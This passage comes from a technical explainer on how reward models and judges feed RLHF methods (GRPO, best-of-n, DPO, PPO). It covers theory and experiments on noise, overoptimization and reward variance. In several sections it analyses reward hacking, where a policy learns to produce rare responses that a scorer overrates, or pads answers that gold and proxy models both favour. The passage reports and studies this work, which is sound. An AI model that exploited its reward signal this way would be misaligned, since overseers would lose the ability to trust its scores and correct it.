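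P's gaps are the true gaps divided by 20, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so P's scores produce exactly the same advantages as true quality. Multiplying all of a scorer's ratings by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, also moved the KL penalty from the reward into the loss, so the scale of the scores no longer changes their weight against the penalty.

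With only two responses, if the scores differ, the division gives the higher one an advantage of 1 and the lower one −1, whatever the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that this keeps only the sign of the difference. Apart from ties, pairwise accuracy on the policy's own responses then describes nearly everything GRPO takes from the scorer. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps. Lambert notes that developers often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than they use for other methods, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the other responses in its group.

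Ties reduce what the policy can learn. T gives A and B the same advantage, so nothing moves the policy from B towards A. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* therefore measures tied pairs and completely tied groups separately. In its example, six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. More than half of the pairs tie, but the group still gives a useful signal because the response that scored 0 gets an advantage of about −2.6.

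The division also enlarges small, meaningless differences. A judge may score the same answer differently when only its presentation changes, a problem that *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses for GRPO. Suppose P's scores contain independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A, the best response, would then get a negative advantage about 19% of the time, and B about 39% of the time. The same noise would almost never change the sign of A's advantage under R, because R's scores are much further apart.

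RLOO would get the signs wrong just as often with P, but its advantages would stay small, so one noisy prompt would hardly move the policy. GRPO scales the advantages up to full size. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the resulting gradient error that is inversely proportional to reward variance. R's variance on this prompt is 700 times P's, so with equal noise the bound is 700 times higher for P.

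*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a system that recommends items, where the reward for an item is the share of people who named it, out of 40 in the example. If one response in a group of eight includes an item that only one person named, and the other seven score zero, that response gets an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if all 40 people had named the item. One training run with this reward became unstable, but another with a control on length worked well, so the paper treats this amplification of small rewards as a worst case.

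In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 chat prompts with a reward model, once with standard GRPO and once without dividing by the standard deviation. Dropping the division raised the policy's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, and from 61.1% to 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts. The explanation fits the mathematics, but there was only one run per setting, and GPT-4o judged the results. Dropping the division also helped on AlpacaEval when the researchers added either of two rewards for diversity. On Arena-Hard's creative writing prompts, it raised the win rate from 65.3% to 71.9% when the added reward favoured unusual word sequences, but made little difference (69.7% and 68.8%) when the reward favoured differences in meaning.

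They found little effect in maths, where a program gave each answer 1 or 0 and the scores had no noise. The division can still change which prompts count most. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives extra weight to questions that the policy almost always or almost never answers correctly, and proposes a version called Dr. GRPO that leaves it out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the weight for very large groups as

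$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

where $p$ is the share of correct answers. A question with a 5% success rate gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a 50% success rate.

The effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on the size of the group. With eight responses scored 0 or 1, the standard deviation can vary by a factor of only 1.5 between groups, excluding those where all the scores are equal. With 64 responses, which *DeepSeekMath* used, it can vary by a factor of 4. Dividing by it mostly changes which prompts are emphasised when the scores are reliable, but makes the policy learn from noise when the scores are noisy and close together.

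### Some uses compare scores across prompts

So far, every comparison has been between responses to the same prompt. Now suppose that P scores four responses to a second prompt. Their true qualities are the same as those of the first four, but P scores each one 0.1 higher. Best-of-n, DPO, RLOO and GRPO would all work exactly as they did on the first prompt. PPO would too, once its value function had learned to predict the higher scores.

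Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective if their difference depends only on the prompt. Such a difference also cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, so a reward model can have a different zero point for every prompt.

This is a problem for anyone who filters training data with a fixed threshold, because a given score has to mean the same thing on every prompt. A rule that keeps responses above 0.505 would keep A and B on the first prompt. On the second, it would keep all four, including the one with a quality of 0.3.

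Conversely, a scorer can distinguish easy prompts from hard ones but not good responses from bad ones to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) splits each score into the prompt's average and the response's distance from that average. If a judge gave 0.9 to every response on easy prompts and 0.2 to every response on hard ones, its scores could correlate well with true quality across a dataset, because answers to easy prompts tend to be better. But it would do no better than chance at selecting a response in best-of-n.

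Landesberg notes that a correlation across all prompts can still be suitable for ranking whole models. If every model answers the same prompts, a different zero point for each prompt cancels out of the comparison, but the gaps between models must still be comparable in size across prompts. For example, a model that wins by 0.1 on nine prompts and loses by 1.0 on the tenth has the lower average, which is right only if the loss is ten times as important as each win. If the models answer different prompts, the zero points must also match.

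### Best-of-n keeps the policy fixed, and online RL moves it

The examples so far use responses that the starting policy often writes. A fifth response, E, appears only once in 10,000 of its samples. E's true quality is 0.1, but P gives it 0.9, perhaps because it is full of confident detail that no bad answer in P's training data had. A benchmark built from the starting policy's responses would almost never include E, so P's measured accuracy would still be close to 100%.

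In best-of-4 sampling, E would appear among the candidates, and win, about 0.04% of the time. A larger $n$ would raise that figure (to about 0.16% for best-of-16) but would not make the policy itself more likely to write E.

Online RL can make E much more common. If E appears in a GRPO group with A, B and C, it gets an advantage of 1.73, while the three better responses get negative advantages. The update makes E more likely, so it appears in more groups and gets more reinforcement. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, E would still appear in training. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question from a set of about 144,000 questions. One pass through such a set produces about 9 million responses, and at that rate roughly 900 of them would be like E.

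The KL penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what the policy can learn from P. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective would write E only 0.5% of the time, but its average quality would be barely higher than the starting policy's. With $\beta = 0.005$, the value that let P reach 0.87 on the original four responses, the maximising policy would write E almost every time.

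Even a test on the starting policy's own samples therefore goes out of date during online RL. To address this, *DeepSeekMath* kept training the reward model on new samples from the policy, mixed with 10% older data. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* instead checks the final answer with rules, which remain valid when the policy changes, so it drops the KL penalty.

DPO lies between these cases. It changes the policy, but in the standard method the scorer only rates responses written before training. If the starting policy wrote them, E would rarely be among them for P to label as the better response. The trained policy could still develop new faults, but training couldn't search for new responses that P overrates, because P would no longer be scoring responses.

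| Use | What it takes from the scores | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | the highest-scoring response to each prompt | the right winner among the policy's samples, with few ties at the top |
| DPO | which response is chosen and which is rejected | correct labels on the kinds of pairs that developers select |
| PPO and RLOO | differences between scores | correct order, gaps that suit the KL penalty, and accuracy on new responses as the policy changes |
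| GRPO | differences relative to the group's spread | correct order, few ties, gaps larger than the noise, and accuracy on new responses as the policy changes |
| Filtering by a threshold | the score itself | the same meaning for a given score on every prompt |
| Ranking whole models | average scores over many prompts | comparable gaps across prompts, and no bias towards particular models |

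## Mathematical results on accuracy and policy improvement

In the simplest model of an imperfect scorer, pairwise accuracy determines how much a policy improves. This no longer holds when the errors are concentrated in the wrong place or when training speed matters.

### Independent normal noise

Suppose a score is true quality plus random noise, $r = q + z$. Across the responses a policy writes to one prompt, quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_q$. The noise is also normal, with standard deviation $\sigma_z$, and has nothing to do with quality. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used this model to relate accuracy to overoptimization. They wrote accuracy as an integral and solved it numerically, but it has a closed form:

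$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. It is 0 for pure noise and 1 for a perfect scorer.

The formula follows from comparing two responses by their difference in quality and their difference in score. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and their correlation is also $\rho$. After rescaling, the quality difference is $u$ and the score difference is $\rho u + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent standard normal variables. The point $(u, v)$ is therefore equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line where the quality difference is zero crosses the line where the score difference is zero at the origin, at an angle of $\arccos \rho$. The scorer gets a pair wrong when the two differences have opposite signs,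 which happens in two opposite wedges between these lines, each with angle $\arccos \rho$. The point falls in these wedges with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$, so accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

If noise varies as much as quality, $\rho$ is about 0.71 and accuracy is 75%.

The same model also applies to best-of-$n$. High scores are partly due to noise, so responses that score $c$ points above average are only $\rho^2 c$ points above average in true quality. Wen and colleagues use this ratio, $\rho^2$, to measure overoptimization. When noise and quality have equal variance, each extra point of score corresponds to half a point of quality.

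Noise also spreads the scores out, which makes the winner's score higher by a factor of $1/\rho$. Let $m_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws (about 1.77 for $n = 16$). The winner's expected score is $m_n \sigma_q / \rho$ above average, so its expected quality is

$$\rho^2 \cdot \frac{m_n \sigma_q}{\rho} = \rho\, m_n \sigma_q$$

above average. A perfect scorer would gain $m_n \sigma_q$, so an imperfect one gains a share $\rho$ of that, whatever $n$ is.

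| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the perfect gain ($\rho$) | Gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 1.04 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.43 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 |

RL gives the same share if you compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting model. At a divergence of $K$, the policy with the highest average score improves true quality by $\rho\,\sigma_q\sqrt{2K}$.

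Increases in accuracy improve quality less when accuracy is already high. Going from 60% to 70% accuracy adds about half a standard deviation of quality, while going from 90% to 100% adds less than a tenth. So even where accuracy ranks policies perfectly, choosing between two of the most accurate scorers may make little difference to quality.

The formula uses accuracy on the policy's own responses to one prompt, which can be very different from accuracy on a benchmark. Suppose a scorer's noise always has a standard deviation of 1. If quality on the benchmark has a standard deviation of 2, because the responses come from strong and weak models, accuracy is 85%. If quality among the policy's own responses has a standard deviation of 0.5, accuracy on them is 65%, and best-of-$n$ achieves 45% of the gain it would with a perfect scorer. The benchmark would still rank scorers correctly if they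 differed only in their amount of noise.

In this model, which assumes independent normal noise, more optimization never lowers true quality. Quality did fall in some of Wen and colleagues' simulations, so independent normal noise can't fully explain their results.

### Errors at the top of the ranking

A scorer could rank responses perfectly except for putting the worst 1% above all the others. Its pairwise accuracy would be 98%, because only about 2% of random pairs contain one of those bad responses. Under the normal model, a scorer with that accuracy would achieve 99.8% of the gain from a perfect scorer.

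Suppose a scorer is accurate except that it ranks a rare kind of bad response above all others. If 1% of the policy's responses are of this kind, best-of-$n$ picks one 15% of the time for $n = 16$, 63% for $n = 100$ and 99% for $n = 500$. Razin and colleagues' proof that perfect accuracy is optimal for best-of-$n$ therefore gives no guarantee for a nearly perfect scorer.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-$n$ can be optimal for a well-chosen $n$ if the policy gives enough probability to good responses, but that it suffers from reward hacking when $n$ is large. The paper also offers an alternative based on rejection sampling whose performance does not get worse as $n$ grows.

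*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against measuring the scorer by its squared error, because doubling every score changes that error but not which response wins. The paper proves that best-of-$n$ is optimal under an error measure based on pairwise comparisons, though hacking at large $n$ remains possible. This supports using pairwise accuracy to measure scorers for best-of-$n$, as long as $n$ is small enough that the $n$ responses are unlikely to include a serious error. For the scorer with the 1% flaw, $n$ would have to stay well below 100.

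RL can do more damage, because it can make the overrated responses common. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove that a low enough average error on the data guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed level of error, there are data distributions on which a reward model meets that level and still produces a bad policy. Penalties for drifting from the starting policy don't remove the problem.

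For example, suppose quality and scores both run from 0 to 1. A scorer gives 1 to a group of worthless responses that make up 1% of the data, and scores everything else exactly right. Its average error is only 0.01, but a policy that learns to write only those responses has a quality of 0. Ruling this out would require an average error below 0.01, or below one millionth if the worthless responses made up a millionth of the data. A test set of a few thousand prompts cannot establish that the average error is below one millionth.

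A KL penalty helps only if it is strong enough. Scorer P overrates the rare response E, which is worthless. If the other 99% of responses all have a quality of 0.5, the policy that maximises the penalised objective produces E 11% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$, but 99.6% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. The scorer's accuracy does not show how strong the penalty has to be.

### Heavy-tailed errors

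How well a KL penalty protects the policy also depends on how quickly extreme scores become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$, as it does for a power law such as $t^{-3}$ but not for the normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed, there are policies with an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from that policy as close to zero as you like.

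Their proof constructs such a policy. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, leaving the relative probabilities of all other responses alone. The average score rises by about $c$ or more, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\text{score} > t)}$$

Suppose $P(\text{score} > t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, 1% of the policy's responses score above 1,000, and the KL divergence is 0.15. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the average score rises at least as much, and the divergence is 0.0003. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, getting 1% of responses above 1,000 would require a divergence of about 5,000.

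If true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting one, because two policies with almost no KL divergence between them can't differ much in average quality. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both the score and the divergence than to find these policies.

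By contrast, they prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, provided quality itself has no upper limit. This is because the best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(q+z)/\beta}$, which equals $e^{q/\beta}\,e^{z/\beta}$. Quality and noise get separate factors, so the policy moves towards quality just as strongly as it would with no noise, although it drifts further from the starting model.

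Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. In the main test, Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average score. These results are reassuring about those reward models, but a sample of 16,000 provides little evidence about rarer responses, and both models are small and old. A judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 can't have heavy-tailed scores, though it could easily have the 1% flaw described above.

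Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal. The scorer is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the average, in either direction. To the middling responses it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Its pairwise accuracy works out at about 70%. Here is the average quality of the responses it selects, next to that of a scorer with independent noise and the same accuracy:

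| Responses kept | Noise only on middling responses | Independent noise |
|---|---|---|
| Top 37% by score | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Top 5% by score | 0.3 | 1.2 |

With light selection, the scorer in Kwa and colleagues' example does slightly better than one with independent noise. With stronger selection it does far worse, because most of its highest scores go to middling responses whose scores are inflated by chance. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality returns to 0, its value before selection, as selection strengthens without limit. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because the very highest scores go to the best of the middling responses, but quality gets close to 1 only at scores too rare to matter. Under either limit, quality stays far below what independent noise would allow, and pairwise accuracy can't distinguish the two scorers.

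### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

So far, every failure has come from ranking some responses wrongly. Razin and colleagues show that online RL can also go badly when the ranking is perfect, because the policy may improve too slowly. Their central quantity is reward variance, defined for one prompt, one policy and one reward model:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

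Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy. It is low when the reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write, even if its scores for other responses differ widely.

The made-up scorers P, Q, R and T show the effect. Suppose a policy writes responses A, B, C and D equally often, with an average quality of 0.60. It has a separate parameter for each response, and training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty. The starting speed is how fast true quality rises at first, relative to how fast it would rise if the policy were trained on true quality.

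| Reward | Scores of A, B, C, D | Variance | Starting speed | Final quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 |
| P | 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 | 0.000125 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.6, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.092 | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| R | 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.0875 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| T | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.8 |

Reward model P ranks every pair of responses correctly, but training on it is 20 times slower than training on true quality. R ranks one pair incorrectly, yet training on it is slightly faster than training on true quality, because R puts a wider gap between the scores of the best and worst responses. Training on Q is also fast, but it leads the policy to the wrong response. In a simulation, Razin and colleagues also found that training on an imperfect reward model worked better early on than training on the true reward.

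Multiplying P's scores by 20 would solve its problem here. But Razin and colleagues compare reward models on a common scale, and their theory limits all rewards to between −1 and 1. Low variance then means that a reward model uses most of its range on responses the policy rarely writes. For example, it might give −1 to gibberish and between 0.49 and 0.52 to anything fluent. Stretching such scores can help, but it also amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

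Their first theorem puts a lower limit on training time. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the policy's average reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

$$t_\gamma \;\geq\; C \cdot \Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and the average runs over the training prompts. The limit applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own scores. Variance has to fall by a factor of eight to double it. R's variance is 700 times P's, so with the same $C$, the minimum time is about nine times longer for P.

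The proof starts from the fact that adding a constant to every score leaves the gradient unchanged, so a response affects the gradient only through the difference between its score and the average. Razin and colleagues then choose a cutoff $c$ and split the responses into those within $c$ of the average and those further away. The nearby responses contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. The distant ones are rare when variance is low, and contribute at most an amount proportional to $\text{Var}/c^2$. Setting $c$ in proportion to $\text{Var}^{1/3}$ balances the two bounds, so the gradient is at most proportional to $\text{Var}^{1/3}$.

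The second step rules out the possibility that a small initial gradient quickly grows. It shows that variance that starts low can only grow slowly, so the gradient stays small for a while. During that time, the policy's parameters and its average reward under any reward function hardly change.

The theorem covers language models that generate one token at a time, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small training steps. The limit is also very loose because the constant $C$ contains $1/(8L^2)$, where $L$ is the maximum response length. For responses of up to 1,000 tokens, this factor is one eight-millionth, so the limit can't be used to predict the length of a real training run. It is also only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress.

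### Perfect but slow, inaccurate but fast

The second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. A perfectly accurate reward model can be chosen so that true quality takes arbitrarily long to rise by $\gamma$. With another reward model, which gets nearly every pair wrong, that rise takes time proportional to $1/\pi_0(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is a particular good response.

Razin and colleagues' slow reward model ranks all the likely responses correctly but gives them almost equal scores. The fast one gives $y^*$ a high score and every other response a low score, in the wrong order. With $N$ possible responses, only $2/N$ of all pairs contain $y^*$, so the fast model's accuracy is at most 0.2% when there are 1,000 responses. The policy can still improve because the fast model ranks a good response first, which is enough.

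The time that the theorem guarantees as "fast" would be astronomically long for real language, where any particular response is extremely unlikely. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. The proof assumes a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response, like the policy in the table above. A real model can learn much faster, because a change that makes one response more likely also affects similar ones, but the theorem doesn't cover that.

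The full version of the theorem holds for almost any two levels of accuracy, measured on any distribution of pairs. A reward model with 90% accuracy can improve the policy more slowly or more quickly than one with 70%. The theorem therefore doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. It concerns how soon the policy improves, and Razin and colleagues expect less accurate reward models to be more prone to reward hacking if training continues.

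Their third theorem shows that which reward model is better can depend on the starting policy. For example, a maths problem might have two good solutions, one using algebra and one using a diagram. One reward model gives a high score only to the algebra, and the other only to the diagram. A policy that often writes the algebra and almost never the diagram will learn quickly from the first reward model. It will learn slowly from the second, which gives nearly all of the policy's responses the same low score, so the variance is close to zero. For a policy with the opposite habits, the result is reversed. In the theorem, both kinds of policy start with the same average quality, so the difference doesn't come from one being stronger.

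No benchmark that produces a single ranking can be right for both policies. The second and third theorems prove that such reward models exist, using examples that Razin and colleagues designed for the purpose. They don't show how common such models are among those trained on preference data, or how often the problem matters in practice.

The most extreme cases may be rare, because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes a reward model like P. A reward gap of 0.01 gives a loss of 0.688, barely below the 0.693 for a tie, so training would widen the gap unless annotators were almost evenly split. But this applies only to the kinds of responses in the training data. If the policy writes something quite different, the loss has done nothing to separate good responses from bad ones.

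### What GRPO's normalisation changes

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which removes much of the reason that low variance slows training. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a tabular policy, the size of the gradient on a prompt is at most the standard deviation of its rewards. Dividing by that standard deviation makes this bound a constant. With exact gradients, training on P would then be as fast as training on true quality, and the proof that low variance slows training would no longer hold.

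*MMR1* (2025) argues, however, that prompts with higher reward variance still guarantee larger improvements under GRPO, after some constants are rescaled. This can't be true of every kind of variance, because true quality has 400 times the variance of P's scores and GRPO computes identical advantages from the two. The claim is more plausible for rewards of 0 or 1, where low variance means the policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. Many groups then contain only equal scores and give no signal.

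*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) interprets dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards as an adaptive step size, with larger steps on prompts where the rewards vary less. Its analysis assumes one correct answer per question and a simplified, log-linear policy. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that when rewards are 0 or 1, in the idealised case of very large groups, GRPO maximises an increasing function of the probability $p$ of a correct response. The weight $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ on each question makes that function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. So on a single question, normalisation changes how fast the policy moves but not which responses it is trained to produce. If a judge marks wrong answers as correct, GRPO will still train the policy to produce them.

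Training uses a limited number of samples, so the noise that GRPO amplifies still matters. The lower bound on gradient error in *RAGEN-2* is inversely proportional to both group size and reward variance. With equal noise, P would need a group of 5,600 responses to have the same bound as R with a group of 8. GRPO thus removes the slowness that Razin and colleagues describe, but training can still work poorly with a scorer that barely separates the policy's responses.

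## Experiments in which one model stands in for human preference

The theorems prove that an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher, but they don't show how often this happens with the reward models that developers actually train. Finding out takes many policies and a reliable measure of how good each one is, and paying people to rate them all would cost far too much. Many researchers therefore let a gold reward model stand in for people. The usual experiment has four steps:

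1. The gold model labels pairs of responses.
2. Weaker reward models, called proxies, learn from these labels.
3. The researchers optimize a policy against each proxy, using best-of-$n$ or RL.
4. The gold model scores the policy's responses.

A proxy's accuracy is then the share of pairs on which it agrees with the gold model, and researchers can measure both accuracy and policy quality on as many responses as they like. They can also train a policy directly on the gold model, which they cannot do with human preferences, to see how good the policy would be if the scorer made no errors.

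### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for these experiments. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold model, which stood in for human preference. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

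As optimization continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the gold score for each method, using the distance $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$ between the optimized policy and the starting one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

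The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to the starting quality at about 2.7 times that distance.

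For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using only data for $n$ up to 1,000. They tested it with $n$ up to 60,000, where the divergence is 10, and it still predicted the gold scores well.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the RL result as a rise proportional to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ followed by a decline. Independent normal noise would produce the rise but not the decline. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data.

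Larger proxies gave better policies, but in RL the advantage appeared late. The same $\alpha$ fitted every size of proxy, and only $\beta$ shrank as proxies grew. The formula therefore predicts the same gold score for every proxy at a KL divergence of 1, and higher scores for larger proxies only beyond that. A developer who stops training early may gain little from a better reward model.

Gao and colleagues also asked whether a proxy's loss on held-out pairs predicts how well it withstands optimization, regardless of its size and amount of training data. They found what they call weak evidence for this in best-of-1,000 sampling. The conditions favoured a strong link because the test pairs came from the same policy and gold model as the training pairs.

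A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It didn't raise the score a policy could reach at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

The same rise and fall in gold score still occurs with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical rubrics reached its best gold score, 31.2%, after about 240 steps. The gold score then declined while the proxy's score climbed to 72%. In the science domain, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

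### The gold model is not a person

A policy can do well in these experiments without becoming more useful to people. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer a response that only appears to do what they wanted, and a simulation leaves out this kind of error. They also warn that scores from different reward models tend to agree, and all of theirs started from GPT-3. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that pads its answers will seem to have improved, so quality as judged by people could peak before the gold score does.

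The same problem applies to judges. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large judge on human preferences, uses its verdicts as the gold standard, and tests smaller judges against them. The paper calls the large judge a "learned anchor" and doesn't treat it as an independent measure of good writing.

These experiments are therefore more useful for testing how optimization works than for predicting how much people will like a policy. For example, they can clearly show whether two proxies that agree equally often with the same gold model produce equally good policies.

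### Ten reward models and 90 comparisons

To study this question, Wen and colleagues combined eight public preference datasets into about 112,000 pairs, then made ten versions of the data by flipping a different share of the labels in each. They trained one reward model on each version, always starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was also their starting policy.

Each of the ten reward models served once as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies. Because every gold model could score every policy, ten PPO runs gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. This design also means that the 90 results are far from independent and that most of the gold models were trained on partly wrong labels.

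Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs. They then used the same 2,733 prompts to test policies, with best-of-1,280 sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of the outcome was

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

where $J$ is the average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two are the policies optimized against the proxy and the gold model. Suppose the starting policy scores 2, the policy optimized against the gold model scores 4, and the one optimized against the proxy scores 3.5. The result is 0.75, so the proxy achieved three quarters of the possible gain. Wen and colleagues call this measure "regret", which normally means a loss, but here a higher number means a better policy. A positive correlation with accuracy is therefore what a benchmark builder would hope for.

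| | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 when they are identical. If independent normal noise were the only source of error, the outcome for best-of-$n$ would depend only on accuracy on the policy's own responses, so its correlation with that accuracy would be 1. The actual correlations are clearly positive but well below 1, and proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different policies.

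The last row measures how well it works to choose the top entry on a leaderboard. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues took the most accurate proxy, found the rank of its policy among the nine, and averaged one divided by that rank. The score would be 1 if the chosen policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second, while a random choice would average 0.31. Choosing by accuracy was better than choosing at random, but under PPO it scored only about 0.5.

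The PPO correlation of 0.61 is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of KL penalties, Wen and colleagues used the same reward models and found a correlation of 0.48 without a penalty, instead of 0.61. The correlation rose to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to responses that the proxies scored accurately. But the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.40, so accuracy predicted the overall ranking better but was less reliable for identifying the best choice.

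Accuracy also did not predict which proxies would lead to overoptimization. As best-of-$n$ selection became stronger, gold scores hardly fell when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but fell for nearly every proxy when it was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Some gold-proxy pairs in the two groups had similar accuracy.

### Why flipped labels are unusual

Randomly flipping preference labels makes reward models worse in a way that developers rarely face. If people prefer one response to another 95% of the time and researchers flip 15% of the labels, that response is labeled the winner 81.5% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap shrinks from about 2.9 to 1.5, but the same response still scores higher, so a reward model could still learn the right order with enough data. Flipping harms reward models mainly by adding noise when data are limited and by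 narrowing the score gaps.

Reward models in normal use also have systematic errors, such as overrating long answers. More data of the same kind won't remove these errors, and a policy can learn to exploit them. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may not apply to reward models that differ mainly in such errors.

Wen and colleagues also tried two other ways of making reward models differ, both with best-of-$n$. In one they started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and in the other they trained each reward model on a different amount of the data. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the amount of data differed, possibly because those reward models were so similar. The strength of the correlation thus depends on which reward models researchers compare.

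### Which test pairs and prompts predict the outcome

Wen and colleagues also looked for test pairs on which accuracy would better predict the outcome. They ranked each prompt's responses by gold score and built tests from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-$n$, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, the best tests paired a response near the top with one from the middle. PPO moves the policy further than best-of-$n$ does, so the proxy increasingly has to distinguish good responses from very good ones.

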